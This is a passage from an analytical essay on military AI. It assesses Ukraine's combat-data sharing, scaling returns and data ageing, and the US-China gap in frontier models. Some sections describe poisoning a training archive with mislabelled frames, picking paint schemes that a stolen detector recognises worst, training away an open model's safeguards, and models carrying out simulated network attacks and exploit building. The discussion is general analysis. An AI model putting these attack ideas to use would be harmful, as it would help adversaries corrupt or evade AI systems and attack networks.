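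*Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that British companies face a further restriction, because they will get anonymised data that Ukraine releases on a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. In March, Defense News had described the datasets as updated in almost real time. If Ukrainian companies face no such delay, they will have fresher footage than their British partners.

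The ban on copying protects the archive better than it protects what a model learns from it. A company presumably keeps its trained model, since otherwise it would have little reason to take part. It could then run the model on drone video from elsewhere and use the most confident detections as labels to train a second network. That network would reproduce some of the first one's mistakes and would not recognize vehicles that appeared later, but the company could build it without further access to Ukrainian footage. Ukraine could forbid this in its contracts, though violations would be hard to detect.

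In this system, the ministry grants licences to the companies. Ukraine's benefit in return is less definite. Fedorov described it as faster progress on autonomous systems for the front. Asters' list of the main points that an access agreement must settle does not include a Ukrainian right to use the finished model. Whether Ukraine receives licences to its partners' models therefore seems to depend on each contract.

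### The agreements with Germany, Britain and Denmark

Fedorov and his German counterpart, Boris Pistorius, signed a memorandum on defence data exchange in Berlin on 14 April 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Germany sign a memorandum on defence data exchange* presents it as Ukraine's first agreement of this kind with a partner. Germany is to get access to data from DELTA and other systems, and to learn how its own weapons perform in the war, including the PzH 2000 howitzer and the IRIS-T air-defence system. Peacetime tests cannot show a manufacturer how a howitzer holds up after years of heavy firing and hurried repairs. The President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Germany Signed 10 Documents at Various Levels* (2026) describes the arrangement more cautiously, as establishing "the intent to create a framework" for exchanging data.

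Britain followed on 24 August and became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs itself. In the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which is not legally binding, Britain and Ukraine promise to respect each other's sovereignty over data and to share the partnership's results with allies only by mutual agreement. The declaration also lists synthetic data, meaning computer-generated examples, as a subject for joint research. If that research goes well, Britain will need less of Ukraine's real footage.

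According to the UK government, one of the first pilot projects uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that will protect a British defence site from protesters and hostile intelligence gathering. For the drone work that comes next, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies in September to propose uses for the platform, especially for technology that still works when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails.

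Britain offered the help of its researchers and companies, and also agreed to let the missile-maker MBDA release classified information about British components of the long-range SCALP missile. DroneXL (2026) describes this permission as part of what Britain gave in exchange for the data, but the British government says only that the data agreement came after it.

Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent that includes access to Avengers Labs (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

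These loose documents let Ukraine change its terms as its needs change, but they give it little leverage over a partner that takes the data and delivers less than it promised.

### Data as leverage for a middle power

Steckler and Winter-Levy think other middle powers should imitate Ukraine's approach. The United States and China have most of the talent, money and computing power behind frontier AI, and Google alone controls about a quarter of the world's computing power. They argue that countries such as France and Japan cannot match this, so they will depend on foreign suppliers and need something to bargain with. They should look for a bottleneck, something the great powers need and cannot easily make or bypass. The Dutch company ASML has one, because every advanced chip factory needs its machines. What they offer should also keep its value after the first deal.

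Combat data would normally fail on that last point, since a partner that has copied the files has little reason to return. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that the ban on copying solves this. A partner must keep working through one centre in the Ukrainian ministry, which can change or withdraw permissions, and a partner that leaves also loses the new footage that the war keeps producing. They do not think Ukraine can credibly threaten to cut anyone off, because it depends too much on stronger partners and the threat would probably hurt Ukraine more than them. They argue that Ukraine instead gains a gentler form of leverage when partners build its data into their own projects and then find it hard to leave.

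Ukraine's drone industry adds to this, because a developer can train a model on Ukrainian data and then test it on Ukrainian hardware at the front. American industry has struggled to keep up. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of drones by 2025 but delivered only hundreds. In March 2026 the Ukrainian company SkyFall won the first phase of Replicator's successor, Drone Dominance, by a wide margin.

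The paper acknowledges several limits to Ukraine's advantage. Combat data lose value as wars change, the United States and Israel have large archives of their own, synthetic data are improving, and other countries may catch up in making drones. Kyiv could also set such strict terms that partners invest in alternatives. According to the paper, none of this is likely to cancel Ukraine's advantage soon, mainly because the American and Israeli records come from such different wars.

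However, partners already have another source of Ukrainian footage. DefenseScoop reports that Enabled Intelligence offers more than 500,000 hours of labelled drone video from Ukraine to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, did not disclose where the video came from.

"Labelled" must mean something less laborious here than drawing a box by hand around each vehicle in every frame. At 30 frames a second, the collection would hold 54 billion frames, and labelling them all by hand at 30 seconds each would take 450 million hours. Software probably made most of the labels, or most frames have none. Even so, one labelled frame per minute of video would come to 30 million, six times as many as Avengers has. If the quality is good and customers receive the files themselves, as buyers of commercial datasets often do, a NATO army could do much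 of its model training without accepting Kyiv's terms.

An alternative supplier of this kind weakens Ukraine's bargaining position but hardly affects the argument about dominance, since neither Russia nor China can become an approved user. Russia's own archive matters more to that argument, because it means Ukraine is not the only side in the war with combat data. The archive does not help Britain or Germany, so they still have a reason to deal with Kyiv.

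It is unclear how much Ukraine has gained from this leverage so far. On the day of the German memorandum, it also signed contracts for American PAC-2 air-defence missiles and German IRIS-T systems. But Germany had been supplying air defences since 2022, so Ukraine might have got these weapons without offering any data. Germany, Britain and Denmark are also middle powers, without the hold on frontier AI that the United States and China have. Ukraine's immediate goal, according to Steckler and Winter-Levy, is to keep American military support, and an agreement with Denmark does little to secure that.

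## Whether a lead in data lasts

A state could lose its lead in combat data even if it keeps all its recordings. The extra recordings may add little to a model's training beyond what a smaller archive would provide, and they become less useful as the enemy changes. The third premise, that a lead lasts long enough to matter, is therefore open to several objections.

### What ten times the data buys

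More data can fix only some of a model's errors. If a tank is parked inside a barn, no number of labelled frames will help a drone see it from above. The remaining, reducible part of the error often falls as a power law:

error = floor + k · D^(−a),

where D is the amount of training data, k is a constant, and the exponent a measures how fast more data helps. Ten times the data multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−a). With a = 0.1 this cuts it by about 21 per cent, and with a = 0.3 by about 50 per cent.

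Suppose the leader's detector misses 30 per cent of targets, including the floor of 10 points. A rival with a tenth of the data would miss about 35 per cent if a is 0.1, and 50 per cent if a is 0.3. In the first case, the leader finds about 50 more targets in every thousand, which is useful but well short of dominance.

Researchers have measured such exponents in satellite imagery and robotics. Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, trained a large network on between 5,000 and a million satellite images to fill in hidden parts of them. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, trained a robot on up to a million human demonstrations and tested it on jobs such as folding shorts and making a sandwich. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, varied how exact a simulated robot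 arm's movements had to be.

| Study | Task | Exponent a | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickrema and colleagues | Filling in satellite images | 0.03 | 7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Stacking blocks 8 mm wide | 0.06 | 13% |
| Shi and colleagues | Household jobs, real robot | 0.08 | 17% |
| Xu and colleagues | Peg into hole, 4 mm clearance | 0.19 | 35% |
| Xu and colleagues | Peg into hole, 10 mm clearance | 0.72 | 81% |

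These tasks differ a lot from finding vehicles in drone video, and the satellite exponent is uncertain because it comes from only three of six training runs; the other three got stuck early. The MITRE researchers who ran them also fitted the total error without subtracting an irreducible floor, so the exponent for the reducible part could be higher. Still, most of these exponents are small. The large one is for the easiest version of its task, and more data helped less as the required precision rose. If the same holds for drones, a bigger archive will improve their ability to hit a truck more than their ability to hit its engine.

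Driving is a closer comparison, because a car's software also has to interpret a changing scene. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving from the robotaxi company Waymo, nearly as much as the 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone video that Enabled Intelligence offers. The researchers measured how performance improved with computing power rather than with data alone. Error fell as a power law, but the curve flattened at the high end, perhaps because the models were approaching the lowest achievable error. The researchers also suggest less fundamental reasons, including training repeatedly on the same data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model that learned by imitating drivers approached a plateau after only about 20,000 scenes.

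### Variety matters more than volume

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the most consistent finding on data in robot learning is that variety matters more than quantity. In one of the clearest experiments, summarised in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. In any one setting, performance stopped improving after about 50 demonstrations. But a robot trained on demonstrations from 32 settings, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each, succeeded about 90 per cent of the time with new objects in new places.

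Shi and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. A set drawn from few scenes gave an average score of 0.33 out of 1, and one that sampled every task and scene gave 0.46. But variety in how fast human operators made the same movement hurt the model's performance. After the team corrected for speed, the score rose to 0.53, about the same gain as from 2.5 times as much training data.

A rival can therefore make up for a smaller archive by choosing and cleaning its frames well. But some kinds of variety are hard to find outside a war. A peacetime army can film its tanks in snow, fog and woodland, but it has to guess what crews will weld onto them after a month of drone attacks. Diminishing returns thus weaken a lead in hours of footage much more than a lead in the range of situations recorded.

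A defender of the premise could point out that the last few errors matter most, at least for a drone that picks its own targets. In the earlier example where 2 per cent of filmed objects were targets, the detector had to reduce its false alarms from 5 per cent of non-targets to about one in 1,300, a 65-fold cut. Achieving that with data alone would require about a million times as much data at a = 0.3, even with no floor. A better sensor would probably cost less. Xu and colleagues found that a camera on the robot's wrist increased the precision that the whole system could reach, which more demonstrations could not do.

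### Striped trucks

In the spring of 2026, as Ukraine stepped up AI-assisted drone strikes on supply vehicles, Russian trucks began to appear in bold stripes. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* likens the pattern to the "dazzle" camouflage that navies painted on ships in the First World War. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* counted at least two patterns within days. Russia had already used similar paint on important military aircraft to confuse missiles that check a target against a stored image.

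The stripes are meant to cause distribution shift. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes the engineer Todd Humphreys, who says the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer look like the training images. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because the developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians would then change the paint, and the cycle would repeat.

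The damage depends on how much of the enemy's fleet has changed. If s is the share of trucks with the new look, the overall detection rate is

(1 − s) · r_old + s · r_new.

Suppose a detector finds 70 per cent of ordinary trucks but only 20 per cent of striped ones. If 30 per cent of trucks are striped, it finds 55 per cent overall, and if all of them are striped, it finds 20 per cent. In war the enemy chooses what share of its trucks to stripe. Detection is easier in this respect for self-driving cars, because pedestrians don't change their appearance to avoid being recognised.

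It is unclear how well the paint works. UNITED24 Media quotes a Ukrainian officer who says it won't stop his side from burning the trucks, though he would be unlikely to say otherwise in public. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) notes that the effect depends on the sensors and algorithms, and on whether a thermal camera is also in use. Ordinary paint does little to hide a hot engine. People also still flew most of the drones as of July 2026, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), and a pilot can recognise a striped truck.

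Retraining also doesn't take much labor. At 30 seconds per frame, one person can label 5,000 pictures in about 42 hours. Finding 5,000 pictures of striped trucks is harder, and only a country whose drones fly over those trucks can do it quickly. Britain's delayed data from Avengers Labs would be least useful here, because the trucks could be repainted during a delay of a few months.

Enemies also change their equipment and tactics. If supply trucks start moving alone at night instead of in daytime convoys, a detector trained on the convoys has to find a single truck by its heat in the dark. New weapons also make parts of an archive obsolete, which happens to the microphone network Zvook whenever Russia introduces a new drone. Interviews for an Australian Army Research Centre study, carried out between 2024 and 2026, suggest that technical adaptation in Ukraine is speeding up, which would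 make recordings go out of date sooner.

### How fast an archive ages

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of ageing in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*. They trained a small language model on old Reddit posts, tested how well it predicted the next word in later ones, and calculated how much fresh text would have given the same error. If 100 megabytes of old text did only as well as 50 megabytes of fresh text, it had lost half its value.

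Posts about ice hockey lost half their value in 2.8 years and posts about world news in 3.0, while posts about history would take about 169 years. The authors conclude that a continuous flow of data is worth more than a fixed stock when the data age quickly.

Nobody has published a half-life for combat data. To see what one would imply, assume that recordings lose half their value every six months. An army that records one unit of data a month for T months then has an archive worth

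V = ∫₀ᵀ 2^(−t/6) dt = (6 / ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−T/6))

months of fresh recording. For a four-year archive, T is 48 and V is about 8.6. Recording for longer barely helps, because even an endless archive would be worth only 8.7 months. Under this assumption, the first sixteen years of a twenty-year archive add about one day's worth of fresh recording to the last four.

Now suppose that the fighting stops and the army records nothing new. A year later, its archive is worth 2.2 months of fresh data. A rival that starts from nothing at that point and records at the army's old rate overtakes it within three months, when the rival's own archive is worth 2.5 months. This result depends heavily on the half-life. The last column of the table takes into account that the older archive keeps ageing while the rival records.

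| Assumed half-life | Value of a four-year archive (months of fresh data) | Value a year after recording stops | Months a new rival needs to match the older archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 months | 8.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 years | 31.3 | 24.9 | 20 |

The half-life of data probably varies widely within one archive. A picture of a particular paint scheme may be useless after a few months, but the hull of a T-72 tank has looked much the same for decades, and a map of bridges would take far longer than six months to lose half its value. Hegseth's twenty years of American records may therefore still be valuable for tasks where little changes, but their age is no advantage in recognising this year's drones.

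Data also tends to lose value in sudden drops. On Reddit, political posts from 2012 lost most of their value around 2015, as the next American presidential election approached. A military archive might hold its value through a quiet year, then lose much of it when the enemy buys a new vehicle.

Diminishing returns reduce the effect of ageing on accuracy. When the archive falls from 8.6 months' worth to 2.2, it loses three quarters of its value, but the reducible error rises by only 15 per cent at a = 0.1 and 52 per cent at a = 0.3. The former leader therefore does not suddenly lose its accuracy, but diminishing returns also mean that its lead over a rival with less data was modest to begin with.

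*Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, 2022) argues that outdated data can make a model less accurate, so an organisation may do better to drop some of it. It also argues that as data ages, a large stock of it becomes less of a barrier to newcomers.

The strongest objection to the model is that it assumes the rival has a war to record, and China has none. If the war in Ukraine ended, a partner holding Ukraine's footage would still have data that China lacked, however old. But that data might not be useful in a new war. Both armies would face an enemy that had changed since the last recordings, and whichever collected and labelled new footage faster could soon be ahead.

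Both sides usually record data while a war continues. If Ukraine and Russia record at the same rate, a head start soon stops mattering. If the data has a half-life of six months, an army that has recorded for one year has about three quarters as much usable data as one that has recorded for four. An army that keeps recording twice as fast as its opponent keeps twice as much usable data, which at a = 0.1 makes its reducible error about 7 per cent lower. New data can therefore matter more than the archive, and a state loses most of its supply of new data when the fighting stops.

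In *From Data to Victory*, Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue that militaries should seek "analytic superiority" rather than race to deploy AI. This superiority comes from the ability to collect and process data, build models and put them into military systems. That ability will probably stay useful longer than any recording. For example, Ukraine's annotators will still know how to build a dataset when the tanks in the present one are no longer in use.

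### What CSET found, and what has changed

The idea that a country can stockpile data like oil was already popular before the war in Ukraine. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called China "the new Saudi Arabia" of data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested the idea for military AI in *Messier than Oil* (2020).

CSET found that comparing countries by the total data they produce is too simple, because a data advantage is specific to an application. The country that first has data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training on a task can move faster on it. China's access to commercial data was unlikely to give it an operational military advantage, since military applications need data from the environments they operate in.

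The first finding has held up well. Ukraine has an advantage in recognising Russian vehicles in drone footage and Russian drones by their sound because it prepared data for those tasks, but it has no such advantage in tracking submarines.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. These companies can draw on larger and more varied datasets, and they test and retrain their software in civilian and security work before it reaches the battlefield. Purely military firms, with closed programmes, have moved more slowly. Other things may also explain the difference, such as better engineers or more practice in releasing software. But civilian data is plausibly useful for military drones, because a pipeline-inspection drone and a strike drone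 both have to recognise vehicles, avoid trees and cope with bad light.

Civilian images also help indirectly. Engineers now usually start with a vision model that has already learned edges, textures and shapes from a huge collection of general pictures, then adjust it with a few examples of the military objects. CSET had expected that new methods might reduce the need for large real-world datasets, but it was unclear at the time whether they would suit military needs.

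### Twenty-four pictures of a tank

*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch experiment that shows how far such methods have come. The researchers adapted a pretrained detector to distinguish 15 military vehicles, including the Leopard and the Russian T-90. They took real pictures from the web and trained on only 8 or 24 of each vehicle. They also made synthetic pictures in two ways. A graphics program rendered 3D models of the vehicles, and an image generator, adapted with the same few real pictures, produced new scenes from written descriptions.

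The team tested every version on 449 real pictures and scored each with mAP50, which runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed vehicles and false detections. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and the area its box shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

| Training pictures | 8 real per vehicle | 24 real per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
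| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, 3D renderings and generated scenes | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| The same, with generated scenes that follow the 3D outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The detector scored just 26.6 when trained on renderings alone, so synthetic pictures were a poor replacement for real ones. They were a good supplement, though, since eight real pictures per vehicle plus the best synthetic set did almost as well as 24 real pictures alone. A side with three times as many real pictures as its rival leads by 20 points when neither uses synthetic pictures, but by less than 7 when both add the best synthetic set.

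The test was much easier than a battlefield. Most of the pictures were close-ups in ordinary colour, and Fokkinga and colleagues warn that small or distant objects could be harder for their method. Web pictures of a T-90 also tend to show the tank whole and clean. The test doesn't show that 360 pictures could replace Avengers' five million frames, but a country that is not at war can evidently build a first version of a detector with little data, and then needs real footage mainly to correct it.

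*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones, because the objects, backgrounds, weather and sensors differ. A developer can narrow this gap by, for example, copying the noise of a real infrared camera, but needs recordings from that camera to do so. Fresh combat footage therefore improves simulations too. An army that has seen the enemy's latest camouflage can put it on a thousand simulated tanks, while a rival that hasn't seen it must guess what it looks like.

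Substitutes for combat data reduce a lead most when the target is well known and its appearance doesn't change. They reduce it less when the target is a weapon first seen last week, so the army with drones over the front keeps its advantage in those cases.

### Decoys, theft and corrupted data

An enemy can also reduce the lead without building its own archive, by corrupting its opponent's data. Decoys are the oldest method, and they require no access to the opponent's computers. A plywood howitzer that draws a drone away from a real howitzer wastes the drone, and it may also damage the next model. If an annotator labels the decoy as a real gun, that false example enters the archive and teaches the model to attack decoys.

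Somebody with access to the archive could do this more efficiently by changing labels or adding misleading frames. In a dataset of five million frames, 5,000 bad ones (0.1 per cent) would barely change the average accuracy. But if they include most of the pictures of one rare air-defence vehicle, the model could fail on that vehicle. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping a separately checked test set for each important target and tracing where every frame came from, which takes more labour as the archive grows and more organisations contribute to it.

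Theft is a more obvious danger. Ukraine keeps its footage inside the ministry's platform, but the trained models are harder to protect because drones have to carry them. A drone that crashes behind enemy lines may have a complete vision model of a few megabytes on board, and encryption protects the model only if the enemy cannot get around it.

A stolen archive loses value as fast as the original. If that value halves every six months, a thief who copied all four years of data would gain the equivalent of 8.6 months of fresh recording, and a year later would have 2.2 months' worth left unless the theft continued. The thief could use a stolen model against its owner much sooner than a stolen archive. Russian engineers with a copy of a Ukrainian detector could photograph a truck in twenty paint schemes, run the pictures through the model, and send the truck to the front in the scheme the model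 recognised least.

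## Frontier models: what they add and whether a lead lasts

Combat data lose value when the enemy changes how its equipment looks, for example by repainting its trucks. Frontier models are less exposed to such changes because they were trained mostly on civilian text, code and images and can work on almost any document or program. They become outdated when someone builds a better model, which now happens every few weeks. A lead in models therefore depends less on what the enemy does at the front than on how quickly a rival can build, download or copy an equivalent.

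### Reading, planning and programming

A large part of intelligence work is reading. Suppose an army intercepts 20,000 messages a day. Reading them at a minute each would take 42 analysts an eight-hour shift. A frontier model can translate them, extract the unit, place and time each mentions, and flag two messages that put the same battalion in different towns. If it misreads 1 per cent, it makes 200 wrong entries a day, so analysts still have to check anything a commander intends to act on.

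A planning staff can ask the model for several ways to take a bridge, the fuel and ammunition each would need, and the enemy's likely response. The fuel figures are easy to check, but nobody can confirm the enemy's response before the operation. US Central Command's use of Claude in the war with Iran suggests that officers find such help useful, but it doesn't show how much Claude improved their plans.

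Software is easier to judge, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Armies need a lot of it, for example to connect Hegseth's "stranded" databases or to adapt a guidance module to a new drone. A good coding model could shorten the programming, though not the test flights.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

To attack a computer system, an attacker usually finds a flaw, such as a place where a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved, and then builds an exploit, an input that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at both steps. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws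 in every major operating system and web browser.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the two steps separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

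The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 level, and in May 262 per cent more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and an organisation that suddenly searches much more will find more flaws even with an older model. The program curl, which transfers data between computers, is a useful check because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

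None of these tests involved a military target. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came somewhat closer with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI cautions that the results do not show how models would perform against defended systems.

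The curl result also suggests that this kind of advantage may not last. A flaw is useful to an attacker only until the owner repairs it, and the owner can look for flaws with the same model. A state with a better model gains most in the period before its rival gets an equally good one and searches its own code. That period is longer when militaries are slow to update the software in ships and missiles.

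### Breaking codes

A government that could read its rivals' encrypted messages would gain a strategic advantage without fighting. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain why AI might help. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos, the American nuclear-weapons laboratory, and Pruet is a guest scientist there. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who come up with one promising new way a year to break encryption by factoring large numbers. That is more than $1 million for an idea that probably won't work. AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars.

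A thousand AI attempts cost $300, or 30 cents each. An attempt could be about three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea and still offer the same chance of success per dollar. This comparison holds only if answers are easy to check. Anyone can verify a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but there is no such test for a campaign plan.

In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. A year later, an unreleased Claude model came closer to producing one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting the model's results on lattice cryptography, which governments are adopting because quantum computers threaten older methods. Its security relies on how hard it is to solve certain problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking'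 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This term describes how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. An example is

n^(log₂ n),

which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. At n = 1,024 it comes to about 10³⁰ steps, against 10³⁰⁸ for 2ⁿ. That would be an enormous improvement in theory, but 10³⁰ steps are still far too many to carry out. The published algorithm has its own formula, so these numbers only illustrate why a fast-sounding attack can be harmless in practice.

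The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it expects the attack to improve. The results therefore did not let anyone read protected messages, but they showed that a model held by one company could find an attack that specialists had missed. A government with such a model would have strong reasons not to publish what it found.

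### How far behind China is

In 2026, some publications reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had nearly closed, while another reported that it had widened. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported in December that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's ranking. The best Chinese model scored 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four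 points in January.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 in the spring. The table gives four of its results as percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 100 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 90 |
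| Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 |
| Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 |

The two models score almost equally on the exam questions, where neither has much room to improve, but differ widely on the practical work. The program-rewriting test is also secret, so developers can't train on it. DeepSeek's model was about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. CAISI is part of the American government and so isn't neutral, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

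CAISI also combines all its tests into one score, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

DeepSeek would succeed about 39 per cent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90 per cent of the time, and about 7 per cent of the time on one that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. The gap between the models can be very large on hard tasks even if it hardly matters on easy ones.

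Artificial Analysis made a similar change to its ranking. Secret questions now make up 60 per cent of the score, and complex tasks for agents (models that act over many steps) make up 55 per cent. The 18-point gap between the best American and Chinese models so cannot be compared with January's four-point gap. But according to Huxiu, the gap under the new rules grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

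Measuring the lag in months avoids some of these problems, but the result depends on the comparison chosen. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models arrive in jumps, so the lag varies with whether one compares a model with the nearest American model above it, the nearest below it, or a smooth line through them all. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a lag of up to nine months in late November. The lead is probably between six and nine months, and it is widest on the long, practical tasks that would interest an army most.

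### The gap in computing power

Computing power is much scarcer in China than good models are. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so the size and number of the cooling units on the roofs indicate how much electricity the buildings can use. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the campus had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

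Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of 3 to 12 per cent. Only two of the other Chinese sites that the researchers reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

Huawei has not sold enough chips to close the gap, even if China has spread them over many smaller sites that this comparison leaves out. By the end of March 2026 it had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, each with about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or about 60 per cent of Colossus 2 alone. Huawei had also sold 600,000 of the weaker 910B.

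China also rents computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put these rentals at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the computing power at Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented computing power is less suitable for an army analysing secret intelligence than for a company training a chatbot, and the host country can cut it off.

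Even Horinger could train a large model. Each H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, the campus would complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A 2023 US order required developers to report training runs larger than that. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips.

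More computing power allows many more experiments between such runs and many more copies of the finished model. If two states had equally good models and one had 14 times the computing power, it could run 14 times as many agents. This would help in a mass search for software flaws or codebreaking algorithms, but would hardly matter for summarising a headquarters' reports, which needs only a small part of one data centre.

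### Models that anyone can download

A state without a frontier model can download an open-weight model that is slightly worse. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. For hacking tasks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

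British and American testers examined one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July, shortly before its planned open release (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of Chrome exploits, the best American models gained full control of the browser in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. K3's safeguards did not prevent the attempts, and a user who has the weights can train away even safeguards that work.

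CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russian developers adapt the French model Mistral, the Chinese Qwen, the American LLaMA and the vision detector YOLO, and run them on closed military networks. They avoid the cost of building a large model from scratch, and they can keep using weights they have already copied despite sanctions.

The Russian military has gained less from language models than one might expect. On a nine-point scale of technical readiness, it rates its AI for images and sound at 6 to 9 and its AI for text at 1 to 3, which means early experiments. CSIS blames immature designs, a shortage of certified software and organisational barriers. These problems, rather than a scarcity of models, hold Russia back, and a better model would not remove them. This weakens the second premise, that frontier models are scarce. It also weakens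 the first, because it shows that a capable model adds little to an organisation that isn't ready to use it.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation lets a rival copy part of a closed model without seeing its weights. The rival sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If an answer consists of the words w₁ to w_N, training lowers

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ),

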